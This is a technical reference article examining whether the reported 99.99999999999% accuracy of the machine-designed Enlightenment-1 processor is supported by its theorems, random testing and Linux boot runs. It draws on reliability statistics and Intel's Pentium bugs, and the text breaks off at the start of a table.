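The first row is a worst case, in which every wrong bit belongs to a different step. In practice, wrong bits would probably come in groups. If a typical error corrupted 16 bits of a register, for example, about one step in 88 billion would be wrong. An error would then occur roughly every five minutes, which would still make the computer useless for most purposes.

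Counting bits also makes a poor circuit look good, because most output bits are copies of input bits. For the instruction `add x3, x1, x2`, a circuit that left every register unchanged would get about 96% of the output bits right, even though it would never execute the instruction correctly.

Counting bits would make the reported figure much easier to reach, because 5.5 billion steps produce 10^13 output bits. To finish in five hours, the 68 servers would have needed to simulate only about 300,000 steps a second in total (also calculated for this reference). This speed is realistic, so counting bits would resolve the problem with the running time. It would also mean that the evidence is 1,826 times weaker than the comparison with Intel suggests.

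### All possible inputs or chosen tests

The preprint formally defines accuracy as a fraction of all possible inputs, and every input counts equally, whether or not a real program could produce it. A pass rate on validation tests counts only the inputs someone chose or generated, so the two measures can give completely different results.

Only about 5% of all 32-bit words are valid instructions for this kind of processor (calculated for this reference), and the correct response to the rest is to report an error. A processor that handled every valid instruction perfectly but failed to report the invalid ones would be wrong on about 95% of all possible inputs. It could still pass every test made from ordinary programs, which don't normally contain invalid instructions.

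Suppose a false constant made a processor never take the jump when two different registers hold equal values. About one random word in 1,000 is a jump-if-equal instruction, and random registers hardly ever match, so the processor would be wrong on only about two inputs in ten trillion (calculated for this reference). This is about twice the error rate the team allows, but almost any real program would soon go wrong.

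Cheng and colleagues argue that a circuit which performs well on random samples should also work on unknown examples, because the samples "naturally capture the property of the target circuit". This is reasonable if the unknown examples are of the same kind as the samples, but not if the samples have random register contents and the unknown examples have the small numbers and repeated addresses of real software. The team addresses this problem well by mixing random inputs with existing programs, but the mixture means the pass rate does not estimate the fraction in the definition.

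Intel had a similar problem with its random tests. With the older tools, a random sequence typically ran for only 3 to 20 instructions before an exception or an unexpected jump interrupted it. Intel worried that such tests would miss bugs that real software could trigger, so its engineers designed Pipe-X to generate sequences that kept the processor's long pipeline full. The billion Pentium 4 tests were therefore random only within chosen limits, and a different generator could have found many more or far fewer bugs with the same number of instructions.

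## What do the paper's two theorems guarantee?

The undisclosed validation tests cannot establish an accuracy of thirteen nines, but Enlightenment-1's designers also offer a mathematical argument. *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* criticizes earlier machine-designed circuits for lacking "a sound accuracy guarantee" and proves two theorems meant to provide one. Theorem 1 is about expanding guessed nodes, and Theorem 2 is about merging nodes that agreed on every sample.

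Theorem 1 is correct, and so is Theorem 2 once its terms are clearly defined. But neither supports an error rate of 10^-13 at the settings the team published.

### Theorem 1: expansion never lowers accuracy

Theorem 1 compares the accuracy of the graph before and after an expansion:

Acc(F_k) ≤ Acc(F_k+1)

F_k is the graph after k rounds of expansion, and Acc is the share of inputs for which it gives the correct output.

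Suppose 16 inputs reach a guessed node, and the correct output is 0 for ten of them and 1 for six. The best guess is 0, which is right ten times. The program then tests an input bit x. Among the eight inputs with x = 0, the correct output is 0 for seven and 1 for one. Among the eight with x = 1, it is 0 for three and 1 for five. The best guesses are now 0 when x = 0 and 1 when x = 1, and they are right 7 + 5 = 12 times.

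The score can't fall, because the program could keep the old guess at both new nodes and still be right for the same ten inputs. It changes a guess only where the other value is more common.

The general proof has the same structure. Let P0 and P1 be the shares of inputs with x = 0 and x = 1. Let a0 and b0 be the shares of correct zeros and ones when x = 0, and let a1 and b1 be those shares when x = 1. The accuracy at the node is then:

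Before: max(P0·a0 + P1·a1, P0·b0 + P1·b1)

After: P0·max(a0, b0) + P1·max(a1, b1)

Each term in the first line is at most as large as the matching term in the second, so the expansion does not lower the accuracy. Applying this to every expanded node proves the theorem. The argument holds for any fixed distribution of inputs, including one taken from real programs.

The 2024 paper describes the theorem as showing that accuracy "is increased gradually up to 100%", but the inequality also allows it to stay the same, as it did in one step of the three-bit example. In an extreme case, where the function equals 1 when an odd number of its 32 input bits are 1, accuracy stays at 50% for the first 31 tests on each path and jumps to 100% at the last one. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't show how quickly accuracy improves.

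The proof also uses the true shares of zeros and ones, which the program can only estimate. Suppose guessing 0 is right for 60% of inputs, and a test splits the inputs into two equal groups in which 0 is right for 52% and 68%. With 100 samples from the first group, the program has a 31% chance of drawing more ones than zeros. It would then guess 1 for that group, and accuracy across both groups would fall to 58% (calculated for this reference). Larger samples make this mistake rare, and later expansions can correct it.

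False constants are a bigger problem because the program stops expanding them. Theorem 1 shows that expanding them further would do no harm, but the program doesn't do so.

### What it takes to reach 100%

Expansion is certain to reach 100% accuracy only when no guesses remain. In the worst case, the program would have to test every input bit on every path, producing a graph with roughly 10^540 leaves, each for a single input. Filling in a table one row at a time would also reach 100% eventually, and would be just as impractical.

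Theorem 1 explains little of the method's success. It applies equally to decision trees, which also split nodes on single input bits but failed on the processor. The method succeeded where they failed because it merges nodes, which Theorem 1 doesn't cover. After a wrong merge, expansion alone can't bring the program to 100% accuracy.

The graph's width can't exceed 10,000, so the program also can't represent the correct function exactly if that function needs a wider graph for the chosen order of tests.

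In the paper on QiMeng-CPU-v2, Cheng and colleagues cite the earlier work as proof that the precision of a BSD can reach 100%. They used a BSD to build a predictor, a component that supplies the data an instruction needs before the previous instruction has finished. They also checked the trained predictor with an SMT solver, which is similar to a SAT solver but can also handle numbers, rather than relying on the theorem alone. If the check fails, their procedure trains the predictor on more examples and checks it again.

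The predictor also has an easier task than a whole processor. When it can't predict a value reliably, it can skip the prediction, which adds one clock cycle but causes no error. Enlightenment-1 has to produce a complete next state at every step.

### Theorem 2: the error from merging

Theorem 2 limits the probability that wrong merges give the graph an error rate above some small value d:

P(error > d) ≤ T / (K·d)

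T is the number of merges, and K is the number of random samples the program uses to compare two nodes. Cheng and colleagues give the full proof in the 2023 preprint. It has five steps:

1. Suppose two nodes have functions that differ on a share r of inputs. One random sample fails to reveal the difference with probability 1 − r, so K samples all fail with probability (1 − r)^K.
2. If all the samples agree, the program merges the nodes and introduces an error rate of r. Otherwise it keeps them apart and introduces no error. The expected error rate is therefore r(1 − r)^K.
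3. This expression is largest when r = 1/(K + 1), and even then it is below 1/K.
4. Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative, with an average of m, reaches d or more with probability at most m/d. Here m is below 1/K, so the error from one merge reaches d with probability below 1/(K·d).
5. For T merges, the probability is at most T times as high, which gives T/(K·d).

The third step works because sampling rarely misses large differences, and small ones cause little error. With a million samples, two functions that differ on one input in 10,000 will almost never pass as equal. If they differ on one input in a million, they pass 37% of the time, so the expected error is about 4 × 10^-7. If they differ on one in 100 million, they pass 99% of the time, but the expected error is about 10^-8 (all calculated for this reference).

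The published proof of the last step has a gap. It shows that each merge probably has an error below d, but this doesn't imply that the whole graph does too, because several small errors can add up to a larger one. The gap is easy to fix by applying Markov's inequality to the total error. The expected total error is at most the sum of the expected errors, which is below T/K, so the same bound follows.

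The 2024 paper defines T and K differently in its main text and its appendix. In the main text, T is the number of node reductions, and K is the number of examples used to check whether functions are equal. In the appendix, T is the number of merging stages, and K is the number of examples used to calculate the Boolean distance. The difference matters because one stage can include many merges, and the program uses Boolean distance to group nodes, not to decide whether they are equal. The proof deals with one pair of nodes at a time, so the main text's definitions are the right ones. Strictly speaking, T should also include comparisons that didn't lead to a merge, since any comparison of two different functions could have led to a wrong merge.

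The samples must also be random draws from the inputs that reach the two nodes. Examples from existing programs can expose differences that random inputs would miss, but they don't count towards K in this proof.

### The bound at the published settings

The team allowed at most a million samples per node, so K is at most 10^6. With the target error rate of 10^-13, the bound becomes:

T / (10^6 × 10^-13) = 10^7 × T

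Even for a single merge, Theorem 2's upper bound on the probability of missing the target is therefore ten million. This bound gives no information, because a probability is never more than 1.

The team has not published the number of merges, but the size of the graph allows a rough estimate. A graph with a million tests has two million exits. About a million of these lead to a test that the program created for that exit. The other million lead to an existing node or a constant, and the program made both kinds of decision by sampling, so T is probably around a million (calculated for this reference).

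The following table shows what Theorem 2 can support if one accepts a 5% chance of failure. All values were calculated for this reference.

| Number of merges (T) | Smallest error rate covered with 10^6 samples per merge | Samples per merge needed to cover 10^-13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10^-5 | 2 × 10^14 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10^-2 | 2 × 10^17 |
| 1,000,000 | none | 2 × 10^20 |

For one merge, the theorem guarantees an accuracy of 99.998%, which is four nines rather than the reported thirteen. For a million merges, the formula gives an error rate of 2,000%, so it guarantees nothing about accuracy.

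Drawing more samples would not have been practical. If the cluster drew 2^40 samples in five hours, it would need 38 days to draw 2 × 10^14. At 2 × 10^20 samples, each merge would take about 100,000 years (also calculated for this reference).

*Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* is right that the probability of a given error converges to zero as the number of samples increases. This is useful because it means the merging rule has no built-in flaw that more data couldn't fix. But the result concerns unlimited sampling, so it doesn't apply to the processor the team built with a million samples per node.

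### A wrong merge in the adder

The 8-bit adder is small enough that the risk can be calculated exactly. Once the program has tested a7 and b7, each remaining function depends on 14 input bits, so it has 16,384 possible inputs. The program compares two such functions on 10,000 random samples.

Suppose one of them is the carry from the lower seven bits, and the other is the same carry with a single exception, when all 14 bits are 1. Each sample has a 1 in 16,384 chance of hitting the exception. The probability that all 10,000 miss it is:

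(1 − 1/16,384)^10,000 ≈ 54%

The program would therefore merge the two functions more than half the time. If the exception applied to only one combination of a7 and b7, the finished adder would give a wrong answer for one of its 65,536 possible inputs.

Theorem 2 is no help here either, because 16,384/10,000 is about 1.6, which is again more than 1. With a million samples, the bound would fall to 1.6%, while the actual probability of a wrong merge would be about 3 in 10^27. The bound can thus be far too pessimistic when the number of samples is large compared with the number of inputs. (All the probabilities in this example were calculated for this reference.)

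For the adder, the program could avoid the risk by trying all 16,384 inputs, which would take only 64% more work than the 10,000 samples. Trying every input isn't possible for a processor node with hundreds of free input bits.

### How much better could the circuit be?

The best defence of the method is that Theorem 2 greatly understates its accuracy. The theorem uses Markov's inequality, which holds for every non-negative quantity with a given average, so it doesn't account for how quickly the chance of a wrong merge falls as the difference between the functions grows. Calculated directly, the probability that a merge with an error of at least d passes K samples is at most (1 − d)^K, which is about e^(−K·d). For a million merges with a million samples each, Markov's inequality gives no guarantee, but the direct calculation gives a 95% chance that every merged node is correct for at least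 99.998% of the inputs that reach it (calculated for this reference).

The main limitation, however, is the number of samples. Even a perfect inequality couldn't establish an error rate as low as 10^-13 from a million samples. Two functions that differ on one input in ten million, a million times the target rate, would still pass as equal 90% of the time.

Another reason for optimism is that an error inside a node affects only the inputs that reach that node. If one input in a billion reaches a node, and a merge there is wrong for one in a million of those inputs, the merge adds only 10^-15 to the error rate of the whole circuit. These contributions can add up, because a level may have thousands of nodes. If every node on a level were wrong for one in a million of the inputs that reach it, the level as a whole would also be wrong for one input in a million.

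The defence therefore depends on most merges being exactly right. This is plausible because a processor uses the same logic for many purposes. For example, the instructions that add two registers, add a constant to a register and calculate a memory address all need the same kind of adder. Merging identical functions causes no error, however few samples the program uses. The true accuracy may well be much higher than the theorems prove, but this argument relies on how processors usually work, and the team would need other evidence to quantify the accuracy.

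Even a very low error rate over random inputs would give limited reassurance, because a wrong merge that causes errors only when two registers are equal barely raises that rate but can still make real programs fail.

### What learning theory can guarantee

Theorem 2 resembles a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, a standard type of guarantee for programs that learn from examples. PAC learning builds on Valiant (1984), *A Theory of the Learnable*, which gave a mathematical account of how a machine can acquire knowledge without explicit programming. Angluin (1988), *Queries and Concept Learning*, defines it in terms of examples drawn from a fixed distribution. The learner must, with high probability ("probably"), produce an answer that disagrees with the truth on only a small share of that distribution ("approximately").

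The PAC guarantee applies to the finished answer, so the number of merges the program made along the way doesn't matter. Angluin considers learners that propose an answer and ask a teacher whether it is correct. If it isn't, the teacher supplies a counterexample and the learner tries again. She shows that random examples can replace the teacher. The learner treats any example that disagrees with its answer as a counterexample, and stops when all the examples agree. An answer with an error rate above e passes q examples with probability at most (1 − e)^q. The number of examples has to increase with each attempt, because every attempt is another chance for a bad answer to pass.

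The program behind Enlightenment-1 similarly tests a circuit, repairs it and tests it again. The team could therefore have obtained a guarantee without either theorem by running enough new random tests on the finished circuit, although guaranteeing 99.99999999999% accuracy would take tens of trillions of tests.

Learning theory also gives a bound based on the number of possible graphs. A graph with a million nodes takes about 51 million bits to describe, so the number of such graphs is finite, and an inaccurate one is unlikely to agree with enough random examples by chance. If the finished circuit agreed with 2^40 independent random examples, its error rate would be below about 3 × 10^-5 with 95% probability (calculated for this reference). This bound covers the whole circuit, but the error rate it allows is more than 100 million times the one implied by the reported accuracy. The bound also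 may not apply, because it assumes that all examples come from one fixed distribution, and the program drew many of them for particular nodes.

Exact learning is much harder. In one of Angluin's examples, a learner has to identify an unknown string of n bits. It can propose a string and learn whether it is right, but each "no" may eliminate only that string, so the learner may need 2^n − 1 questions. For 14 bits, as in the adder with one exception, that is 16,383 questions. For the processor's input bits, it is roughly 10^540.

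An exception for one input adds at most about 1,800 nodes per output bit (calculated for this reference), so knowing that the correct circuit is small wouldn't solve the problem. A PAC learner avoids the problem by ignoring exceptions that its examples almost never include. A processor designer can do the same only if those exceptions are harmless in use.

### Comparing graphs with random numbers

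Random testing is much more powerful when a program has complete graphs of both functions. *Equivalence of Free Boolean Graphs can be Decided Probabilistically in Polynomial Time* (Blum, Chandra and Wegman, 1980) introduced a fast test for a family of graphs that includes ordinary BDDs. *Probabilistic Representation and Manipulation of Boolean Functions Using Free Boolean Diagrams* (Shen, 1994) explains the test and uses it to decide which nodes to merge.

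The test gives each input bit a random number from a large finite set, such as the remainders after division by a prime, instead of just 0 or 1. It then calculates a value for every node from the bottom of the graph to the top:

value(node) = x · value(exit for 1) + (1 − x) · value(exit for 0)

Here x is the random number for the input bit that the node tests, and the two leaves have the values 0 and 1. The formula has the same structure as Boole's expansion but uses ordinary arithmetic. The value at the top of the graph is its signature. Two graphs of the same function always have the same signature, even if they test the bits in different orders. The probability that two graphs of different functions share a signature is at most n/S, where n is the number of input bits and S is the number of possible values.

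A function that equals 1 only when all 14 of its input bits are 1 differs from the constant 0 on one input out of 16,384, so 10,000 ordinary samples would again miss the difference 54% of the time. The constant's signature is 0, and the function's signature is the product of 14 random numbers, which is 0 only if at least one of them is 0. Each number has 65,537 possible values (a prime), so a single signature misses the difference about 0.02% of the time (calculated for this reference), far less often than 10,000 samples do.

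Every input for which a function equals 1 contributes to the function's signature, whereas an ordinary sample checks one input and gives no information about the others. Shen calculates the risk for a circuit with 100 inputs and a million merges, using four signatures per node and 65,536 possible values. The probability of even one wrong merge is below 5.42 × 10^-6. Matching this with ordinary random inputs would, in the worst case, require trying more than 99.999% of all 2^100 possibilities.

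The test would also scale to a graph the size of Enlightenment-1's. With 1,798 input bits, a million merges and 2^64 possible values, one signature per node would keep the probability of any wrong merge below about one in ten billion (calculated for this reference).

The designers of Enlightenment-1 couldn't use this test to decide on merges, because their oracle accepts only zeros and ones and can't calculate what a processor would output if an input bit were 17. A function's signature depends on its outputs for all possible inputs, so calculating the signature of an unknown function requires either a complete description of the function or an impossible number of examples. The BSD program has neither when it compares two unfinished nodes. Building both graphs first wouldn't help, because the program would have to build them from samples, and matching signatures would show only that the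 graphs agree with each other, not that either agrees with the oracle.

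## How many random tests would establish the figure, and what would they miss?

The two theorems concern how the program builds a circuit. A tester can instead treat the finished processor as a black box, feeding it inputs and comparing its outputs with the oracle's. If the tester draws the inputs independently at random from one fixed distribution, the number of tests determines how low an error rate the results can support.

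### The rule of three

Suppose the processor gives a wrong answer for a share p of the inputs in that distribution. It passes one random test with probability 1 − p, and it passes N tests in a row with probability:

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

A processor with a high error rate is unlikely to get through a long series of tests. Statisticians usually rule out every value of p that would have produced such a clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−pN) equal to 0.05 gives pN = 2.996, so the highest error rate they can't rule out is:

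p ≈ 3/N

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not seen a particular complication. After 300 operations without that complication, a surgeon can be 95% confident only that the risk is below 1%.

For an error rate of 10^-13, the rule requires 3 × 10^13 tests without a failure, three times the number of instructions in Intel's tests of the Pentium 4. The table shows what smaller numbers of tests would support (all values calculated for this reference).

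| Tests passed without a failure | Error rate supported with 95% confidence | Chance that a circuit with an error rate of 10^-13 passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 3 × 10^-9 | 99.99% |
| 2^40 (about 1.1 × 10^12) | 2.7 × 10^-12 | 90% |
| 10^13 | 3 × 10^-13 | 37% |
| 3 × 10^13 | 10^-13 | 5% |

The team reported fewer than 2^40 training examples. Even passing that many fresh tests without an error would have supported only eleven nines of accuracy. A circuit with an error rate exactly at the claimed limit would still pass all of 10^13 tests more than a third of the time, so passing them all is weak evidence that the true error rate is lower.

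A single failure raises the limit from 3/N to about 4.7/N, so the team would need 4.7 × 10^13 tests for the same claim. A repair resets the count to zero, because the earlier tests were run on a different circuit. Suppose the team ran 10^13 tests on each of three versions, and every version had an error rate of 10^-13. The chance that at least one version passed all its tests would be 75% (also calculated for this reference).

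The rule also applies only to independent tests, but successive instructions in a program are closely related. Ten trillion instructions from real programs could therefore provide much less evidence than ten trillion random tests.

### Could the cluster have run enough tests?

The servers' Xeon Gold 6230 processors have 20 cores each and a base speed of 2.1 GHz, which makes 2,720 cores across the cluster. To run 3 × 10^13 tests in five hours, each core would have had to complete about 610,000 tests a second, or one every 3,400 clock cycles. (All the estimates in this subsection were calculated for this reference.)

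A program that evaluated the 4.27 million gates one by one, for one input at a time, would be more than a thousand times too slow. A faster program would use 512-bit registers to evaluate each gate for 512 inputs at once. At one gate per clock cycle, each test would then take about 8,300 cycles on average, and the whole set 12 hours. If the team had first reduced the circuit to 200,000 gates, the time would fall to about 35 minutes.

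The oracle would also have to supply 3 × 10^13 correct answers. If a software simulator could execute a million unrelated steps a second on each core, computing them would add about three hours. With an ordinary Verilog simulator, at an assumed 10,000 steps a second per core, the tests would take nearly 13 days.

The servers could therefore have run enough tests within a day, but only with software written for the purpose, and probably not during the five hours in which they also built the circuit.

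The manufactured chip could execute 3 × 10^13 instructions in about 28 hours. That many independent random tests would take longer because the tester would have to load new values into the registers before each test. Filling the 31 general registers takes at least one instruction each, so the tests would take more than five weeks on one chip, not counting the time to read out the results.

### Errors per step and errors per hour

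A processor executes so many steps that testing can feasibly establish an error rate of 10^-13, but at that rate it would still make an error about every nine hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli call a system's reliability low if it fails more than once in 1,000 hours, and call the system "ultrareliable" if it fails less than once in ten million hours. If every wrong step counted as a failure, Enlightenment-1 at the claimed limit would fall well within the low category.

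Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, wrote about software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. Software doesn't wear out, so a program is either correct or incorrect from the start. Its failures look random because its inputs come from the outside world and only some of them expose a fault. The same is true of a processor's logic, though not of the physical chip. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the need for accuracy with Intel's Atom C2000, a faulty processor that led Cisco to set aside $125 million in 2017. The fault was in a clock circuit that degraded with use, so even perfect logic would not have prevented it.

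If a system receives K inputs per unit of time and each causes a failure with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in time t is:

P = 1 − e^(−Kpt)

Butler and Finelli apply this to a system that must have at most a 10^-9 probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. With ten inputs a second, the permitted error rate is 2.78 × 10^-15 per input. At that rate, a tester would wait about 1.1 million years on average to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies side by side would shorten the wait to 114 years.

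In the time that system receives one input, Enlightenment-1 executes 30 million steps. To meet the same requirement, it would need an error rate of about 9 × 10^-23 per step, roughly a billion times lower than the reported one. By the rule of three, a single chip would have to run without error for 3.4 million years to establish that rate (calculated for this reference).

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that a tester can run much faster than in normal use. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing can be enough. A processor already runs at full speed in normal use, so the tester can only speed up testing by adding more chips, FPGAs or servers.

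### What can a tester conclude from a clean run?

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approach the problem by asking how long a system that has worked so far will continue to work. They start with an observer who knows nothing about the failure rate. After a time t0 without failure, the observer's probability that the system will survive a further time t is:

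t0 / (t0 + t)

The chance of running as long again without a failure is therefore only 50%. If Enlightenment-1 had passed 10^13 independent tests, this observer would give it an even chance of passing another 10^13, which is about nine hours of use. For a 99% chance, it would need to have passed about 10^15 already (calculated for this reference).

An observer with good reasons to trust the design could be more confident. Littlewood and Strigini accept this but insist that the prior belief have a scientific basis. In one of their examples, an observer wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing. The tests add so little evidence that the observer must almost believe the million-hour figure before testing begins.

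The difficulty remains even if engineers repair the system between tests, because common errors appear early and the rest take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli describe an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

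The repair loop behind Enlightenment-1 should show the same pattern, since tests expose frequent errors first. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can make ordinary software much worse, but the loop has an advantage here because expanding a faulty BSD node changes the output only for inputs that reach that node.

The later article *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) says that faster and cheaper computers have made very large test runs feasible. Other doubts then matter more, such as whether the oracle and the comparison software are correct. For example, a comparison program that accidentally ignored the control and status registers would report no errors in them after any number of tests. An engineer who thinks there is a 1% chance of such a mistake can't become 99.9% confident in the processor just by running the same program for longer.

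The 2011 article also separates the probability that a system is perfect from the rate at which an imperfect one fails. The distinction is useful for Enlightenment-1 because its logic could be completely correct. Suppose an observer assigns a 50% probability to the circuit being perfect and 50% to it having an error rate of 10^-13. After 10^13 successful tests, the probability of perfection rises to 73%. If the alternative error rate is 10^-14, it rises only to 52% (both calculated for this reference).

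The number of tests needed depends heavily on the assessor's starting beliefs. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) address this by calculating the worst case across a collection of possible starting beliefs. An assessor could apply this method to Enlightenment-1 after learning how many tests it had passed and how the team had chosen them.

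### A processor that cannot branch

These calculations apply only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about software, which can be much more reliable for one user than for another.

The processor in the earlier example is perfect except that it never jumps when two different registers hold equal values. A uniform random input exposes this error only if the ten bits that identify the instruction encode `beq` ("branch if equal") and both registers hold the same 32-bit number. This happens about once in 2^42 inputs, an error rate of 2.3 × 10^-13, ignoring the small share of instructions that name the same register twice. The processor would have a 78% chance of passing 2^40 uniform random tests and about a 10% chance of passing 10^13 (calculated for this reference).

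Yet the processor couldn't run ordinary software. Programs use `beq` to check whether a search has found its target, a text has ended or a memory address is missing. If one instruction in 100 is a `beq` that should jump, the processor would typically make an error within a microsecond, compared with about four hours between errors on uniform random inputs (also calculated for this reference).

A processor could also meet the team's target with a fatal fault in its "store-conditional", an atomic instruction that programs use to claim a shared resource. The instruction succeeds only if the program has already reserved the same memory address, and a program whose attempt fails tries again. If the processor keeps the reserved address in a register and requires an exact match, a random input must contain the right 15 instruction bits and a matching 32-bit address for the instruction to succeed,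 which happens at most once in 2^47 steps. If every store-conditional failed, the error rate would therefore be at most 7 × 10^-15 (calculated for this reference), but the first program that needed the instruction would keep trying forever.

Uniform random tests can also miss a whole instruction. For example, programs use `ecall` to request services from the operating system. All 32 of its bits are fixed, so a billion random instruction words have a 79% chance of not including it (calculated for this reference).

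A tester can transfer a result from one distribution to another only by limiting how different they are:

error rate in use ≤ M × error rate in tests

Here M is the largest factor by which any input is more common in use than in the tests. If M is 1,000 and the test error rate is 10^-13, the error rate in use is at most 10^-10. For the faulty `beq`, the error rates in the tests and in use differ by a factor of about 44 billion under the assumption above, so M must be at least that large. When the tests use uniform inputs and the processor runs real programs, M is so large that the formula gives no useful guarantee.

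### Were the training examples uniform?

The `beq` example also suggests that the program did not choose every bit of the training examples uniformly, because Enlightenment-1 would then almost certainly have failed to learn this instruction. *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* describes the training examples as "randomly sampled", which could mean uniform sampling but does not have to.

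A million uniform samples would almost certainly contain no match between the two registers, so the program would wrongly treat the comparison's output as constant. It would need about 13 billion samples for a 95% chance of at least one match.

Further expansion would eventually make the error visible. If the program had already tested 14 pairs of matching bits, the other 18 pairs would agree about once in 262,000 samples, so a million samples would contain about four matches. The program would never get that far, however, because it would already have accepted the constant. (All the figures in this example were calculated for this reference.)

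There are about 1,000 possible register pairs. If each pair had its own node with a million samples, the chance of finding a match at one or more nodes would be roughly one in five. A match would help only the pair at that node, and the rest would remain broken.

The manufactured chip runs Linux, so it must be able to take these jumps. The examples used to design it were therefore almost certainly not all uniform. This assumes that the program followed the published sampling limit and rule for constants, and that nobody corrected the comparison by hand. The useful examples could have been there from the start or come from failed tests during the repair loop.

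This conclusion fits the team's reported use of both existing programs and random inputs. The 2024 paper also mentions constrained test generation, in which engineers limit or steer the random choices. For example, a generator could give two registers the same value in one test out of ten.

### Would several circuits be safer than one?

Since the program can build a circuit in five hours, a team could make three, run them side by side and accept the majority answer. If each had an error rate of 10^-7 and their errors were independent, two would be wrong on the same step only about three times in 10^14 steps (calculated for this reference). The team could then support a very low combined error rate by running a modest number of tests on each circuit.

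Butler and Finelli examine the same idea for software and conclude that assuming independence is unsafe. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each received a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others for every version. This would be a serious problem for BSDs trained on uniform samples. Three training runs with different random numbers would probably all miss the case where two registers are equal, and the three circuits would then give the same wrong answer.

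### Two arithmetic bugs at Intel

Intel's Pentium 4 shows how rare a dangerous error can be. Before the chip went to the manufacturer, engineers found a fault in how it multiplied floating-point numbers, which computers use for fractions and very large values. According to Bentley, the fault occurred only when the processor was set to round results up and both numbers had a particular pattern of bits. Each number had a 1 with 14 zeros directly above it and only zeros below it, and the positions of the two 1s added up to 54.

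Random numbers meet the condition about once in 5 × 10^20 multiplications. Even if all 10^13 instructions in Intel's billion tests had been random multiplications with the right rounding setting, the chance of finding the bug would have been about one in 50 million. A 95% chance would have required 1.5 × 10^21 multiplications, or about 160,000 years at 300 million a second (both calculated for this reference). Intel found the bug through formal verification.

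In 1994, Pentium processors that Intel had already sold sometimes gave wrong results when dividing floating-point numbers. The chip used a built-in table of about 1,500 numbers to calculate quotients, and five entries were missing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Does Your PC Have the Pentium Bug?* When a division needed one of these entries, the chip used zero instead of two.

Intel estimated that one in nine billion random pairs of numbers would trigger the error and that an average user would encounter it once every 27,000 years. These figures imply about 900 divisions a day (calculated for this reference).

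IBM suspended sales of its Pentium computers and estimated that a user who did spreadsheet calculations for 15 minutes a day would get an error every 24 days, about 400,000 times as often as Intel had estimated. Most of the gap comes from the number of divisions. IBM assumed 4.2 million a day, about 4,600 times as many as Intel. The remaining factor of about 90 comes from the error rate per division, because IBM did not assume uniformly random numbers (the breakdown was calculated for this reference). Gwennap noted in the trade journal Microprocessor Report that simple arithmetic in a common spreadsheet program could reproduce the error.

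The Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt found an even wider range of error rates, from one in 40 billion for perfectly random numbers to one in a few thousand for the most vulnerable applications, according to Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*. These rates differ by a factor of about ten million on the same chip.

Intel eventually agreed to replace the processors without asking customers to prove they needed a replacement. The bug cost the company $475 million (*Intel's $475 million error*, 2024).

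Random testing could have found the Pentium's division bug. About 27 billion random divisions would have given a 95% chance of seeing it, though a billion would have missed it nine times out of ten. But the Pentium would have looked extremely accurate in a test that mixed division with other instructions. If one instruction in 1,000 was a division of random numbers and the chip was otherwise perfect, its error rate would have been about 1.1 × 10^-13 per instruction (all calculated for this reference). The accuracy reported for Enlightenment-1 implies almost the same error rate, 10^-13.

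## What does booting Linux show?

A processor can pass trillions of random tests and still fail in ordinary use, so the designers of Enlightenment-1 also booted Linux and ran standard benchmark programs on the manufactured chip. Those successful runs rule out most errors that ordinary software would often trigger, but booting Linux runs far too few instructions to establish an error rate as low as 10^-13.

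### What the team ran

Before tape-out, the team checked the netlist on FPGAs. Designers like to boot an operating system on FPGAs because simulating a boot in software is slow. In *OpenRISC System-on-Chip Design Emulation* (2016), Linux started on a small processor in about 30 seconds on an FPGA, while a simulator would have taken about three hours. Cheng and colleagues don't name the programs they ran on their FPGAs.

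On the finished chip, the team ran three kinds of software:

- Linux, with version 5.15 of its kernel, the central part of the operating system.
- SPEC CINT2000, a collection of twelve integer programs that includes a compression program, a C compiler and a chess program.
- Dhrystone, the small benchmark from 1984.

The preprint shows the text that the chip printed while booting Linux, running the compression program (164.gzip) and running Dhrystone. Of the three, the compression test checks correctness most strictly, because it decompresses its own output and compares the result with the original data. Booting Linux includes no such check and counts as a success if the system starts.

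The papers don't state how many times the processor booted Linux, how long the system kept running, whether any run failed, or which input size the team used for the SPEC benchmark. They also don't mention the RISC-V compliance tests, a public set of small programs that check individual instructions against the specification.

The SPEC result may also not be independent of the design process, because *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* mentions the SPEC CPU benchmarks as a typical source of examples. Linux 5.15 is a better test in this respect. It came out at the end of October 2021, only weeks before the design went to the manufacturer, so the program probably didn't learn from that version. But much of the kernel stays the same between versions.

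Linux normally needs multiplication instructions, which Enlightenment-1 lacks. Miura, Miyazaki and Kise (2020) state in *A portable and Linux capable RISC-V computer system in Verilog HDL* that a 32-bit RISC-V processor must support multiplication and atomic instructions to run Linux. The team must have either compiled the software without multiplication instructions or emulated them in software whenever the processor rejected one. The second method would have tested the processor's error handling very thoroughly, but the papers don't state which method the team used.

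### What a boot exercises

RISC-V has three privilege levels. Machine level has full control of the hardware, supervisor level is for the operating system, and user level is for ordinary programs. A boot normally passes through all three. SiFive, which designs RISC-V processors, explains that a small program at machine level gives the kernel a description of the hardware and a standard way to request services. The kernel then sets up memory and a timer at supervisor level and starts the first program at user level.

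| Function | Use during a boot | Likely effect of a common fault |
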